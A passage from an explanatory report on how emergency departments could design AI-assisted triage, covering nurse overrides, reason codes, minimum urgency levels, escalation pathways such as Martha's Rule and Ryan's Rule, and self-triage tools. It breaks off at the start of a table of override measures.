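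The main reasons to ask nurses for a provisional level are that it keeps them in practice and records their judgment before the software influences it, since its effect on accuracy is untested in triage. Entering it takes only a tap or two. The software should prompt for it with every patient. If it did so only before proposing a low level, nurses would soon learn that the prompt meant a low level was coming.

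The model shouldn't receive the nurse's provisional level. Everett and colleagues instructed their model to analyse each case before considering the doctor's answer, but the transcripts suggested that it leaned towards that answer anyway. *Clinician input steers AI toward accurate and harmful recommendations* (2026) reports that this influence can make a model's recommendations better or worse. If a model has used the nurse's level, its agreement with her partly reflects her own opinion.

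### Raising and lowering a level

Existing systems differ most in how they treat downward overrides. At Haukeland University Hospital in Bergen, nurses use a Norwegian version of the South African triage scale and must consult a physician before lowering a patient's triage level (Markussen, Brevik and colleagues, 2023, *Validation of a modified South African triage scale in a high-resource setting*).

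| System | Raising the level | Lowering the level | Described by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dutch telephone triage | Nurse, often after asking a general practitioner | Same as raising | Erkelens and colleagues |
| Ontario eCTAS | Nurse, with a reason | Not allowed | McLeod |
| Manitoba, when pain doesn't match appearance | Nurse, as far as she judges right | Nurse, by one level at most | Southern Health |
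| South African scale, 2012 manual | Senior nurse or doctor | Senior nurse or doctor | Department of Health |
| Haukeland, Bergen | No stated limit | Only after consulting a physician | Markussen and colleagues |
| Ambulances in one Swedish region | Nurse | No manual option | Deshayes and colleagues |

Some later versions of the South African scale allow only upward overrides, but the original manual sets no such limit and describes when a level may be too high. For example, someone with tuberculosis or HIV may normally breathe fast, so the points score overstates the urgency. The manual tells inexperienced staff to ask a senior doctor or nurse to review the score rather than discount it themselves.

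Over four years in Bergen, 86% of patients who died within 24 hours or were transferred directly to intensive care or an operating theatre had been triaged to the top two levels. Those levels held 27% of all visits, and 85% of the patients in them had none of these outcomes, although some will have needed other urgent treatment. A scale that restricts downward overrides can evidently be sensitive, though with a large top group. But Markussen and colleagues don't report how often nurses overrode the scale or compare the restriction with another rule, so they haven't tested the restriction itself.

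*Call Characteristics of Patients Suspected of Transient Ischemic Attack (TIA) or Stroke* states that Dutch nurses mostly overrule the software only after consulting the supervising general practitioner. The improvement for stroke calls was therefore partly due to the doctors, and a hospital where nurses override alone can't count on the same result.

A reasonable rule would let a nurse acting alone raise a patient's urgency from any level, with immediate effect, or lower it by one step from level 3 or 4. A larger reduction, or any reduction from level 1 or 2, would need a second clinician. This rule is an inference from the usual view that undertriage is more dangerous than overtriage. No trial has compared such a rule with one that treats upward and downward changes the same way.

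The best argument against requiring a second opinion before lowering a triage level is that downward overrides can be good decisions, as they seem to have been, on balance, for the Dutch callers with shortness of breath. Nurses may also enter a milder pain score to get a lower level if overriding is too much trouble. But the extra work needn't be large. If a department sees 200 patients a day and nurses seek a second opinion on lowering the level for 5% of them, ten two-minute conversations would take 20 minutes of a senior colleague's day, though most would probably fall in the busiest hours.

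### Asking for a reason

Dutch nurses can override a triage level without giving a reason, whereas Ontario nurses are prompted for one as soon as they pick a different level from the menu. Requiring a reason produces more complete data, but it also makes disagreeing slower than agreeing, so a nurse with patients waiting may accept a level she doubts.

Recording the urgency level the nurse chose matters more than recording her reason, and in many of the Dutch stroke calls the record didn't show the level she had acted on. The screen should therefore let her change the level with one tap, move the patient to the new level immediately, and ask for the reason afterwards. She could give the reason at the end of the shift, but by then she may know how the patient fared and remember her reason differently.

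Nobody seems to have compared coded reasons with free text in triage. Codes are quick to enter and easy to count, while free text can describe a problem that the designers didn't foresee. A short list of codes with an optional comment would keep most of the benefits of both. The proposed list below sorts overrides by what someone should do about them.

| Reason | Example | What should follow |
|---|---|---|
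| Looks sicker or better than the data | Grey and sweating with a normal pulse | Clinical review of similar cases |
| New information | A relative reports a sudden change | Consider adding a question |
| Wrong or missing data | The oxygen probe had slipped | Correct the entry and recalculate |
| Rule missing or out of date | The menu lacks a new modifier | Repair the software |
| Doctor's advice | The supervising doctor wants an ambulance | Record who decided |
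| No space or staff | No appointments left tonight | Tell managers and leave the model alone |
| Other | Free text | Someone reads it |

Nurses may be reluctant to choose "no space or staff", because doing so admits that the triage level doesn't reflect the patient's condition. But *Performance of the Dutch Triage standard in managing fever in children* lists a busy schedule among the reasons nurses overrule the software. If the list omits this reason, or managers punish nurses for using it, nurses will record the same overrides as "looks better than the data". Hurried nurses will also tend to pick the first code on the list, so reviewers should check a sample of codes against the notes.

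Manitoba's experience shows why the list needs a code for missing rules. Southern Health asked for overrides while its software lacked the new modifiers. These overrides pointed to a defect in the tool, and counting them by modifier would have shown which gaps affected the most patients. The missing complaints were harder to detect. Many, such as leg swelling and problems after childbirth, had been in the guidelines since 2016, but nurses couldn't use them until the update. If a woman came in with a problem a week after giving birth, the nurse had to choose another complaint. When the level for that complaint looked about right, the record showed neither an override nor a defect. A "no complaint fits" button would have caught these cases.

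### Levels that nobody may lower

Triage scales already contain minimum levels. Under the South African manual, an adult is red, whatever the points score, if they have an obstructed airway, a current seizure, a burn to the face or airway, a blood glucose below 3 mmol/L or a cardiac arrest. In Manitoba, a patient on chemotherapy with signs of infection is level 2. An AI system should apply such rules after the model has run, so that a low predicted risk doesn't override them.

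Few of these minimum triage levels should be absolute. The minimum for a patient who is having a seizure can be, because there is hardly ever a good reason to lower that patient's level. For tearing chest pain, signs of a new stroke or reduced consciousness, a senior clinician should be able to assign a level below the minimum after examining the patient. This division is again inferred, since no study has isolated the effect of a minimum level on patients.

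A minimum urgency level produces many more false alarms when it covers a common complaint. If the Dutch telephone services had given every caller with chest discomfort a high urgency level that nobody could lower, they would have caught the 41 urgent patients they still missed after overrides. But false alarms would have risen from about 1,142 to 1,738, or roughly 15 more for each additional urgent patient caught. The South African scale does list chest pain as "very urgent", with a ten-minute target. A hospital can handle the extra false alarms more easily than a telephone service because it can do an ECG on the spot.

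Minimum levels also depend on what the nurse enters. Shared Health's *Canadian Triage Acuity Scale (CTAS) Interactive Quick Look Booklet* (2023) tells staff that when several complaints fit, they should select the one that allows the most urgent level. This makes staff less likely to miss a minimum by choosing a vaguer complaint. For mental health problems, Bullard and colleagues note that vital signs and pain rarely reflect the risk, so a list of minimum levels based only on measurements would not protect those patients.

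Measurements can be wrong, too. If a slipped probe shows an oxygen saturation of 70%, the nurse should replace the reading, and the minimum should then disappear without an override. A falsely high reading is more dangerous. *Nurse-led digital triage and health literacy navigation* warns that pulse oximeters overestimate oxygen saturation in patients with darker skin. A minimum that takes effect below 92% will therefore take effect later for these patients than for others, so a normal reading should never cancel a minimum based on visible difficulty breathing.

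### What the screen shows about uncertainty and missing data

The tool in the three American departments shows the level and a short explanation. A designer could add the probability behind the level, a note that the patient is close to a cut-off, or a list of information the model didn't have.

Explanations alone are weak protection against wrong AI advice. *AI Consilium* (2026) cites a randomised study by Jabbour and colleagues in which systematically biased AI advice made clinicians less accurate, and visual explanations didn't eliminate the effect. In one of the datasets that Berger and colleagues analysed, expert dermatologists did no better with AI advice and explanations than with the advice alone. To catch an error, a nurse more often needs to know what the model left out than which inputs it used.

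The software could prompt staff for a missing measurement only when it might change the triage level, because they would soon click past a list of missing data on every screen. If nobody has counted the patient's breaths, the software could calculate the level once with 16 breaths a minute and once with 28. If the level is 4 both times, no prompt would appear. If it changes from 4 to 2, the software would prompt staff to count the breaths before it proposes a level. The same method could flag patients near a cut-off, for whom an override would depart only slightly from the model's calculation. The method is cheap to build but hasn't been tested at a triage desk, and it can't detect missing information that the model doesn't use, such as the patient's colour.

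### When the system fails

A total system failure is easy to notice, and Southern Health planned a paper triage record for such outages. It also says that every triage space should have a paper guide to the Canadian scale. Nurses can use the guide only if they still know how to apply the scale, which is another reason to have them choose a provisional level when the system is working. A department also needs a recent printed list of who is waiting and at what level, because staff may lose access to the queue during an outage.

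Partial failures are harder to notice. If the link to the health record breaks, a model may treat every patient as having no medical problems and keep proposing triage levels, most of them slightly too low in urgency. The safer design withholds the proposal and shows the nurse which link has failed. This causes more interruptions, and a department with an unreliable network might lose the tool for hours a week. But nurses are used to triaging without advice, and if the tool kept running they might not notice that its advice had got worse and might trust it as much as before.

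When staff later enter triage levels from the paper record, they should enter them as the nurse's own. If the software calculates levels retrospectively, the data will include agreements and overrides that never happened.

### Older patients and patients who need an interpreter

A hospital could protect older patients by lowering the model's cut-offs for them, by setting a minimum urgency level, or by requiring a second look before anyone over a certain age is assigned to level 4 or 5. The Canadian frailty rule sets a minimum urgency of level 3 for anyone who shows general weakness, and doesn't apply to people over 80 who are obviously robust.

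Moving all older patients up automatically would raise the priority of many who don't need it. In Stockholm, the oldest green patients had excess mortality of roughly two percentage points, so an automatic rise would move about 50 patients for each excess death, and earlier care would prevent only some of those deaths. In Bergen, where the same scale applied to all adults, triage already put 28% of over-65s without severe illness in the top two levels, compared with 22% of younger adults. Lower cut-offs for older patients would widen that gap.

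A second look by a colleague takes staff time, but it avoids moving a whole group of patients up the queue. Suppose the software would place ten patients over 80 in level 4 or 5 each day, and a colleague spends three minutes with each. That takes half an hour, and if she moves three of them up, the other seven stay at their original level. We don't know whether she would pick the right three. She should give her own level before she hears the first nurse's, or she may just repeat it.

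Adjusting the cut-offs makes little sense for patients who need an interpreter. Speaking another language doesn't make a person sicker, but it can leave the nurse with an incomplete history. At Kaiser Permanente, nurses undertriaged 3.3% of patients whose primary language wasn't English, so automatically raising the triage level for all of them would have moved up about 29 patients who didn't need it for each one who did. A better safeguard marks the history as incomplete, keeps the triage level provisional, and requires a reassessment once an interpreter is available. If the wait is long, the nurse can still act on vital signs and appearance. The software must also distinguish patients who report no chest pain from those who couldn't be asked.

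Translating the screen may not make the model accurate enough. *An Integrative Review of Automation Integration in Emergency Nursing Practice* cites research from Lebanon in which AI triage needed extensive adaptation to local diseases, language and ways of describing illness before it was acceptably accurate. No published trial supports any of these language safeguards.

### An 82-year-old with weakness

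A neighbour brings in an 82-year-old man who has felt weak since yesterday. He is alert, with a pulse of 88, a breathing rate of 18 a minute, a systolic blood pressure of 118, a temperature of 37.7 °C and an oxygen saturation of 95%. The AI places him in level 4. The South African points score would also rate him as low urgency. He gets one point for his breathing rate and one for needing help to walk, which makes him green.

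The nurse has watched the patient lean on his neighbour's arm, and she enters level 3 before the AI's level appears. The software then applies the frailty rule, which sets a minimum of level 3 because he is over 80 and weak. The screen shows "3, minimum for frailty" with the model's level 4 beside it. In a department without that rule, the screen would show 4, and the nurse would have to override it to assign level 3.

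The screen also shows that the model didn't use his medicines or his ability to walk, so she asks about both. He takes a beta blocker, which could be holding his pulse down, and the neighbour says he walked to the shop on Monday. He has started coughing, so the lower fever threshold for older patients with a possible infection applies, and his temperature is no longer reassuring.

A second nurse assesses the patient without knowing the model's level or the first nurse's. She counts 22 breaths a minute and also chooses level 3. If either nurse thought he looked septic, she could raise him to level 2 without asking anyone. They leave him at 3, and the first nurse selects "new information" as the reason and types "walking until Monday". The software separately stores the model's 4, the first nurse's provisional 3, the frailty rule's minimum, the final 3 and the reason. If it stored only the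 final level, nobody could later tell whether the nurse, the model or the frailty rule had determined it.

Without a rule, another nurse might have left him at level 4. When Deshayes and colleagues gave Swedish ambulance nurses written cases, agreement was lower for non-specific symptoms with near-normal vital signs, and 69% of all upward overrides started from green, the lowest level. The frailty rule makes triage of such cases more consistent, but it also applies to an 82-year-old who twisted a knee playing tennis. His nurse can mark him as robust and leave him at level 4 with one tap, and the design should not require more than that.

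### From reason codes to a corrected model

A single override for a weak 82-year-old could reflect one nurse's preference. But if nurses raise 60 patients over 75 with weakness from level 4 over three months, and 45 of the comments mention a sudden loss of mobility, the model probably lacks a useful input. The developer should then collect the cases of all weak older patients whom the model placed in level 4, including those whose level the nurses accepted, and have clinicians who haven't seen the levels review them alongside later outcomes. Reviewing only the overridden cases would leave out patients whose urgency both the nurse and the model underestimated.

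The remedy depends on what the review finds. If weak older patients are often urgent regardless of other factors, a minimum level or a lower cut-off will help. If only those who recently stopped walking are urgent, the software needs a new question about that. The developer can test a cut-off on past visits, but not the new question, because nobody recorded the answers. The developer would have to add the question and collect answers for a while without letting them affect the proposed level.

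Retraining the model on the levels that nurses finally chose would be quicker, but those levels contain the nurses' errors as well as their corrections. Suppose 200 equally ill patients belong in level 3, but the model places them all in level 4. Half of them need an interpreter. Nurses raise 40 of the 100 patients who don't need an interpreter, but only 15 of the 100 who do. The old model treated the two groups alike, but a new model trained on the final levels can learn to rate patients who need an interpreter as less urgent. This can happen even without a field for language if other inputs, such as a short history, indicate which patients need an interpreter.

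The other 145 patients cause a second problem. Nobody raised their level, so they enter the training data as correct level 4s. Some nurses will have accepted the level because it was on the screen, yet their agreement would count as independent confirmation of the old model's rating when the new model is trained. Nurses can also misjudge patients without AI. *Evaluating Large Language Model‐Assisted Emergency Triage* describes how an early sense that a patient is stable can bias a nurse towards too low an urgency level. And if Dutch nurses lower urgency levels on busy evenings, a model trained on their decisions could learn to rate patients as less urgent at busy times.

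Overrides still contain useful information, as the Montreal results suggest, but it is safer to use them to find cases for review than to treat them as the correct answers. The correct answers should come from patient outcomes and from a panel that doesn't know what the nurse or the model chose. This is slow, and both sources have their own biases, but they are less likely to repeat the model's errors. No published study seems to have compared retraining a triage model on overrides with retraining it on outcomes and panel judgments. Until one does, a hospital should ask its supplier which triage levels the model learned from, and should record the model's version with every override, because an objection to an earlier version may not apply to the current one.

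## Escalation after the first triage decision

A correct triage level at the desk protects the woman with belly pain only until her condition changes. When her pain and pulse rose in the waiting room, a second nurse moved her to level 2. But if every cubicle is full and the only senior doctor is busy with a cardiac arrest, she will still be in the waiting room after her level is changed. She gets help sooner only if somebody has a duty to come to her and the authority to find her a bed.

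Staff can also fail to escalate when they have all the warning they need. Gifford and Kennedy (2024), in *Ryan's Rule*, describe a woman in early labour in Queensland who felt she was "going to have a heart attack". Her blood pressure was 190/115 and had been high for hours. It had met the criteria for an emergency call several times, but her clinicians assumed she was anxious and didn't call. She got proper treatment after she asked for an independent review herself.

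### From a trigger to someone at the patient's side

An escalation pathway specifies in advance what happens when a waiting patient may be getting worse. The time limits below are illustrative, since no study seems to have compared different ones.

| Step | What the department decides beforehand | The woman with belly pain |
|---|---|---|
| Trigger | Which signs, worries or delays start the pathway | Pulse 118 and pain 9 at 21:40 |
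| Named responder | One person on this shift | The senior doctor who carries the escalation phone |
| Time limit | How soon the responder must reach the patient | 10 minutes |
| Next person | Who gets the call when the limit passes | The surgical doctor on call, at 21:50 |
| Authority to move | Who can free a space without asking anyone | The nurse in charge moves a stable patient to a chair |
| Closure | What ends the escalation | The doctor records a plan, tells the woman and sets the next check |

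The escalation clock should run from the trigger until somebody reaches the patient. If it stops when the doctor presses "acknowledge", a busy doctor can silence the alarm and forget about it. It helps if software calls the next person automatically, because a nurse may hesitate to go over a colleague's head.

Gold Coast University Hospital runs a similar pathway for calls from patients and families. Gifford and Kennedy describe how a clinical coordinator takes the call, checks that the patient doesn't need the emergency team, then reviews the patient and agrees a plan with the staff. The coordinator can bring in another independent reviewer and then the executive on call. Someone from the hospital later phones the patient to ask whether the outcome was satisfactory.

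NHS England's *Martha's Rule* gives English hospitals more freedom to set their own roles and procedures. Its core standards require a prompt review by a skilled clinician who isn't responsible for the patient's ongoing care, and feedback to whoever raised the concern. A hospital could therefore meet the standards on paper without having decided who will do the review at 3 a.m. if the usual reviewer is busy.

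### What should set off an escalation

Vital signs are the easiest trigger to automate, and an AI model can recalculate the triage level whenever a nurse enters new ones. But if nobody has measured the woman's pulse since she arrived, the model's only new information is the time. Normal readings can also mislead, particularly in older patients.

On English wards, patients, families and staff often call for an urgent review when the patient's vital signs look acceptable. In NHS England's *Martha's Rule Programme March 2026* (2026), hospitals had an early warning score, which adds up points for abnormal vital signs, for 2,255 of the calls about acute deterioration between June 2025 and March 2026. The score would not have triggered a review in 1,816 of these calls (81%). Reviewers still changed the treatment, or moved the patient to another team or level of care, in 1,248 of those 1,816.

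These calls show that a department relying on vital signs alone would miss some patients who need treatment. The 81% figure isn't the share of deteriorating patients that early warning scores miss, because the calls are mostly about patients whose scores were low. When a score triggers a review, the patient usually gets one, so the family has less reason to call.

Staff concern seems to be a more specific trigger than family concern. Reviewers judged that 60% of staff calls under Martha's Rule related to acute deterioration, compared with 29% of family calls and 20% of patient calls. Staff know what deterioration looks like, but they may also call only when they are fairly sure. They can't notice deterioration in a patient they haven't checked for two hours.

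Using elapsed time to trigger reassessment covers patients nobody is looking at. NSW Health (2018) tells emergency departments in New South Wales to reassess waiting patients regularly, particularly once they pass the maximum wait for their category. Western Health, a hospital network in Melbourne, has waiting room nurses who give priority to category 3 patients and to anyone who has waited too long.

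The drawback is the workload. Suppose 40 people are waiting, with 2 at level 2, 20 at level 3 and 18 at level 4. At the Canadian intervals of 15, 30 and 60 minutes, they need 8, 40 and 18 checks an hour, 66 in total. If each check takes two minutes, that is 132 minutes every hour, more than two nurses could do even without a break. On a crowded night nearly everyone becomes overdue, so the trigger no longer distinguishes one patient from another.

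A workable compromise is to let a bad vital sign or a nurse's concern start the full pathway, and elapsed time prompt a brief check. In that check, the nurse asks what has changed, looks at the patient's colour and breathing, and repeats the measurements if anything seems different. The software can sort overdue patients by risk, so that the nurse checks a frail 82-year-old before a man with a sprained wrist.

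There is little direct evidence that re-triage at fixed intervals prevents harm. The nearest randomised evidence concerns HIRAID, a framework for how emergency nurses assess patients after triage, escalate concerns and hand over. Deakin University's *the nursing system saving lives in emergency departments* (2025) links to a trial that randomised groups of staff or departments to adopt HIRAID at different times, aiming to reduce deterioration after admission. Because the framework changes several parts of care at once, even a clear benefit wouldn't show how often staff should recheck people in a waiting room.

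### Calls from patients and families

Martha's Rule and Ryan's Rule are named for children who died after hospitals failed to act in time, Martha Mills in England in 2021 and Ryan Saunders in Queensland in 2007. Patients, families and carers can use either rule, and staff can also use Martha's Rule. *A cross-sectional survey analysis of patient and family knowledge* distinguishes systems that people can call directly from systems that require them to go through the treating team first. Ryan's Rule is the second type. According to a Queensland Parliament document, someone who is still worried after talking to the treating staff should speak to the nurse in charge, and only then phone 13 HEALTH, which transfers the call to the hospital at once.

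| | Martha's Rule, England | Ryan's Rule, Queensland |
|---|---|---|
| Calls | 13,481 in 19 months to March 2026 | 13,977 in 130 months to September 2024 |
| From family or carers | 72% | 50% |
| From patients | 14% | 38% |
| From staff | 14% | 2% |
| Reviews that changed care | At least 19% of all calls | At most 48% of reviews, 2019–2023 |
| Moved to intensive, high-dependency or coronary care | 1.5% of calls | 0.4% of reviews |

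The English and Queensland figures for changes in care aren't comparable. The English 19% counts only changes after calls about acute deterioration, where 58% of reviews led to a change. Another 3,340 calls raised a different clinical concern, such as delayed medicine, and some of those must have changed care as well. The Queensland figure counts every review except the 52% that made no change to planned care, so it includes referrals to the complaints process.

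A call may be useful even if it doesn't change the patient's care. Gifford and Kennedy report that reviewers resolved a communication problem in 14% of cases, which may be all a frightened family needs. But 22% of patients who answered the follow-up survey said their needs had not been met.

Neither service has overwhelmed its hospitals with calls. In 2023 Queensland had one call for every 719 episodes of care. Sources disagree about misuse, however. Gifford and Kennedy conclude that people rarely use Ryan's Rule for anything other than its purpose, but in a member poll reported in AMA Queensland's *Occupational violence due to inadequate real-time ED data* (2025), over 57% of doctors said that people were using it outside its limits. The doctors' association links the problem to a new public website of waiting times, which led patients to expect a shorter wait than they got. Both accounts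 could be right, because the poll counts doctors who have noticed misuse, and a whole department can hear about one memorable call. Neither source gives the share of calls that were improper.

Many people who could call never do. Healthwatch Swindon's *Martha's Rule* (2026) found that only 43% of 115 people surveyed had heard of the rule. *Patient and relative understanding of Martha's Rule* cites evidence that patients find it hard to remember the procedure while their condition is worsening. This is one reason not to rely on patients to call. It may also partly explain why families make most of the calls in England, though a patient who came alone has no one to call for her.

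NHS England compared the patients in its acute deterioration calls with all hospital inpatients. Children under 16 made up 6.7% of the calls but 9.2% of inpatient episodes, and people in its "other" ethnic group made up 2.0% of calls and 2.9% of episodes. People from the poorest fifth of areas accounted for more of the calls (25.8%) than of the episodes (21.3%). In 4% of the calls, the patient's recorded language wasn't English, but without a comparison figure we can't tell whether that is low. A group could be under-represented in the calls because its members deteriorate less often.

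None of these data show how many deaths the calls prevented. The three-year study described in NIHR's *National Martha’s Rule Summative Evaluation* will examine patient outcomes and inequalities, but it has only just started.

### From the ward to the waiting room

The ward finding that carries over best to the waiting room is that patients and relatives can notice something the measurements miss, because a daughter knows what is normal for her father just as well in either place.

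The response transfers less well to the waiting room. A ward patient has a bed, a nurse and a treatment plan that an independent reviewer can question. A patient in the waiting room may not have a plan yet, and there is often no bed to move them to. Nearly everyone there is worried, so many of them could say "I'm getting worse and nobody is listening". The reviewer on a ward usually comes from another team, but a call from the waiting room may go to the same doctor everyone else is waiting for.

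About 18% of Ryan's Rule reviews from 2019 to 2023 came from emergency departments, although many of those patients may already have been in a cubicle. In England, seven hospital trusts tested Martha's Rule in emergency departments between September 2025 and March 2026. Healthcare Today's *Martha’s Rule to be rolled out to all A&Es* (2026) reports that the trusts received 69 calls and needed no additional clinical staff. Some calls led to urgent surgery or intensive care, but the article doesn't give the number. The NHS now plans to extend the rule to all emergency departments and their waiting rooms by March 2028.

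The pilot's 69 calls average about ten per trust, or one or two a month. A department could handle that many with little extra work, so the pilot provides little evidence of what happens when the phone number is well known and the waiting room is full. The Queensland service is also less tested at night, since most Ryan's Rule calls come between 10 a.m. and 5 p.m., according to the Patient Safety Commissioner's *Introducing Ryan's Rule, the forerunner of Martha's Rule*.

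A waiting room phone line needs a call-taker who can tell deterioration from frustration and take both seriously. A caller who complains about a five-hour wait may mean that the pain has become unbearable. The call-taker should ask what has changed since the patient arrived before deciding who should respond.

### When the patient is alone with the tool

If a symptom checker wrongly advises self-care and doesn't send the case on, no clinician will ever know that it made a mistake.

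Omaolo, Finland's national symptom checker, has a partial remedy that still relies on the user to act. The service saves the answers of users who identify themselves and prompts them to send these to a regional health professional (Liu, Kaila and Koskela, 2024, *Triage Accuracy and the Safety of User-Initiated Symptom Assessment*). When it detects alarm symptoms, it tells the user to contact the nearest emergency department.

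Liu and colleagues compared the Omaolo symptom checker with triage nurses for 877 patients at Finnish health centres. The nurses assigned their own triage level before seeing the checker's. The two agreed exactly in 53.7% of cases, and the paper reports that 97.6% of the checker's assessments were safe. An assessment counted as potentially unsafe if the nurse thought the case urgent and the checker advised non-urgent care or self-care. This measure ignores over-triage, so a tool that sent everyone to hospital would score 100%. The checker gave 21 potentially unsafe assessments, affecting 2.4% of all patients but about 6% of the 344 who needed urgent treatment in the nurses' view. Its sensitivity was only 62.6%.

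A panel reviewed the 21 cases and found no sign of harm. But five of its nine members worked on Omaolo's development, and the study collected no medical records. The 15 symptoms it covered included sore throat, knee pain and headache, but not chest pain. Because every patient saw a nurse straight afterwards, the study couldn't show what people do when the checker's advice is all they have.

A tablet app tested in Turkey in 2025 erred much more towards caution. Önler, Serin and Caglar built the app on the logic of the Manchester system and, in *Agreement and Classification Performance of a Mobile Self-Triage Application* (2026), compared it with emergency doctors, who didn't see its output. Among 2,274 patients, the app matched the doctor for 42.6%, overtriaged 51.1% and undertriaged 6.3%. Its sensitivity for urgent cases was 93.9% and its specificity was 28.7%.

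Part of the overtriage may come from the starting value of the pain slider. Patients with pain but no warning signs rated their pain on a slider from 0 to 10 that started at 5, and a score of 5 made the case urgent. Anyone who confirmed the slider without moving it was therefore in the urgent group.

The low undertriage rate is less reassuring for the patients the app rated non-urgent. The doctors considered about 75 of these 372 patients urgent, or one in five. The study had also excluded anyone with unstable vital signs, so it did not test the app on the most dangerous cases. The app could not triage another 970 people, 29.9% of those who registered, who chose "Other" because none of its 11 complaints fitted.

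Self-triage can also overestimate urgency for most patients but underestimate it for some of the sickest. *A Comparison Between Computer-Assisted Self-Triage by Patients and Triage Performed by Nurses* (Trivedi, Littmann and colleagues, 2021) tested a short questionnaire on 492 people in Saskatoon. The questionnaire overestimated urgency in 65% of them and underestimated it in only 8%. But it rated 17 of the 47 people whom nurses put at level 2 as less urgent, according to the paper's table (the text implies 11).

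Chatbots accept any complaint, which avoids the "Other" problem, but they have also undertriaged emergencies. In a *Nature Medicine* study, Ramaswamy and colleagues (2026) gave ChatGPT Health written cases. It recognised classic emergencies such as stroke but undertriaged 52% of emergencies overall. In some cases of diabetic ketoacidosis, which can kill within hours, it advised the patient to see someone in the next day or two. Because the cases were constructed, the 52% doesn't estimate how often real users get dangerous advice. Newer models may do better.

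A more accurate model may not be enough, because the user decides what to type and what to do with the reply. Bean and colleagues (2026), also in *Nature Medicine*, randomly assigned 1,298 people in the UK to work through medical scenarios with a language model or with whatever they would normally use. The models alone chose the right course of action 56% of the time. People using them chose it less than 45% of the time, no better than the control group. The models in that trial are now old, but a better model still can't account for symptoms the user doesn't mention.

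Users must therefore be able to reach a person even when the tool doesn't recommend it. Every screen should offer this option, including the one that recommends self-care, and selecting "Other" should lead directly to a person. Advice such as "Contact a professional if you are worried" is not enough. The tool should pass on the user's answers, so that the user needn't repeat them, and show how soon someone will respond. If the user doesn't answer when the nurse calls back, the nurse needs a rule for trying again or sending help. For a suspected stroke or heart attack, the tool should connect the user to the ambulance service instead of queuing the case for review. If nobody is on duty, the screen must make that clear.

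Such a route also needs staff. If a service handles 1,000 self-triage sessions a day and 30% of users choose "Other", it will need to answer 300 people. At five minutes each, that is 25 hours of nursing time a day, which could well cancel the saving that led the service to buy the tool.

### Six escalations at eleven at night

Suppose a department has one doctor for escalations, and each review takes ten minutes, so the doctor can do six an hour. If eight escalations arrive every hour from 22:00, eight patients will be waiting by 02:00, and the last of them will wait 80 minutes for a review that should have come within ten. If three of each hour's eight escalations are questions about the length of the wait, and a clerk can answer them, the doctor has five an hour to review and can roughly keep up.

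Escalations also arrive in clusters. For example, six might come in within a few minutes at 23:00. The pathway should rank them by how much harm another ten minutes of waiting could cause and whether a responder could prevent that harm.

| Rank | Patient | Who raised it | First action |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Man, 58, grey and hard to rouse | Another patient | Emergency team and resuscitation space |
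| 2 | Woman, 34, with asthma, can't finish a sentence | Waiting room nurse | Treatment in her chair, then the doctor |
| 3 | Woman, 71, belly pain, pulse 118 | Timed recheck | Cubicle, repeat blood pressure, then a doctor |
| Not yet known | Man, 84, fell this afternoon, "not himself" | Daughter, by phone | One-minute look by a nurse |
| 5 | Man, 45, back pain, rated very urgent by a tablet | Self-triage app | Nurse asks about warning signs within 15 minutes |
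| 6 | Man, 25, sprained wrist, four-hour wait | Patient, by phone | Clerk asks what has changed and explains the wait |

The ranking does not depend on the order of the calls or the status of the caller. Staff calls are more often about real deterioration, but that average is a poor reason to put a particular daughter's call last. The tablet's "very urgent" rating is weak evidence of urgency if nearly half its users receive it, as happened with the Turkish app.

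The 84-year-old can't be ranked until somebody looks at him. The nurse finds that he doesn't know what month it is and that he takes a blood thinner, so he may be bleeding inside the skull. He moves up to the same priority as the two women. He needs a scan more than a long examination, and the doctor can order the scan in a few seconds without leaving the resuscitation room.

The doctor will be with the 58-year-old until about 23:25. Three other patients shouldn't wait that long, and ranking them more carefully won't help. The nurse in charge already knows the doctor won't come, so she should skip the ten-minute limit and call the intensive care doctor for the asthma and the surgical doctor for the belly pain. She should also move a stable patient out of a cubicle to make room. A sensible rule is to call for help from outside the department once more patients need immediate care than there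 are staff to respond. If no one else is in the building, the hospital has a staffing problem that no triage system can solve, and managers need the record of unanswered calls as evidence of it.

A man with back pain drops a place in the queue whenever someone sicker arrives. Each time, he needs a new deadline and a named person responsible for meeting it, and the software shouldn't allow a second postponement until somebody has looked at him. He may have a strained muscle, but if he has also lost feeling between his legs, he needs an urgent scan.

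## How to measure whether overrides work

The override rate is the easiest thing to measure about overrides, but it is a poor guide to whether they help patients. A rate of 1% could mean that the model is rarely wrong, or that nurses accept whatever it recommends. Suppose two departments have the same override rate and each sees 300 critically ill patients. In each department, nurses move up five of these patients whom the model had undertriaged. If the model had undertriaged 6 in the first department and 60 in the second, 1 patient remains undertriaged in the first and 55 in the second.

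A high override rate alone doesn't show whether the overrides were appropriate. *Appropriateness of Overridden Alerts in Computerized Physician Order Entry* (Poly, Islam and colleagues, 2020) reviewed 23 studies of software that warns doctors about prescriptions. Average override rates ranged from 46% to 96%, and the share of overrides that reviewers judged appropriate ranged from 29% to 100%. In one intensive care study, doctors overrode about 80% of allergy alerts and 87% of drug interaction alerts. Reviewers judged 83% of the allergy overrides appropriate, but none of the drug interaction overrides.

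Two randomised trials had similar override rates but opposite results. *Machine learning assisted differentiation of low acuity patients at dispatch* (Spangler, Morelli and colleagues, 2026) studied Swedish dispatchers who had one free ambulance and at least two low-priority patients waiting for it. Dispatchers who saw which patient the model ranked highest chose a different one in 19% of cases. They sent the ambulance to the patient with the worst vital signs 68.3% of the time, but would have done so 72.2% of the time if they had always followed the model. The 126 overrides therefore led to a net loss of about 26 correct decisions.

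*Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues, 2024) analysed a trial in Wisconsin in which judges saw a computed recommendation on whether to require cash bail. The judges went against the recommendation in about 25% of cases, and their decisions were more accurate than the recommendations alone would have been. So overrides made decisions worse on balance in Sweden and better in Wisconsin, a difference that could not have been predicted from the override rates.

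### Eight measures and a worked example

Suppose a department has 10,000 visits, 300 of them by patients who turn out to be critically ill. The AI misses 60 of these and raises 1,500 false alarms. Nurses move 400 patients up into the urgent group, of whom 30 are critical, and move 200 down out of it, of whom 6 are critical. (All these numbers are invented, and the example ignores changes within the urgent or non-urgent group.)

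| AI's level | Nurse's decision | Critical | Not critical | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Urgent | Keeps it | 234 | 1,306 | 1,540 |
| Urgent | Moves down | 6 | 194 | 200 |
| Not urgent | Moves up | 30 | 370 | 400 |
| Not urgent | Keeps it | 30 | 7,830 | 7,860 |
| Total | | 300 | 9,700 | 10,000 |

Six of the measures come straight from this table. Time to response and the share of unrecorded overrides need other data.

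| Measure | Formula | Result |
|---|---|---|
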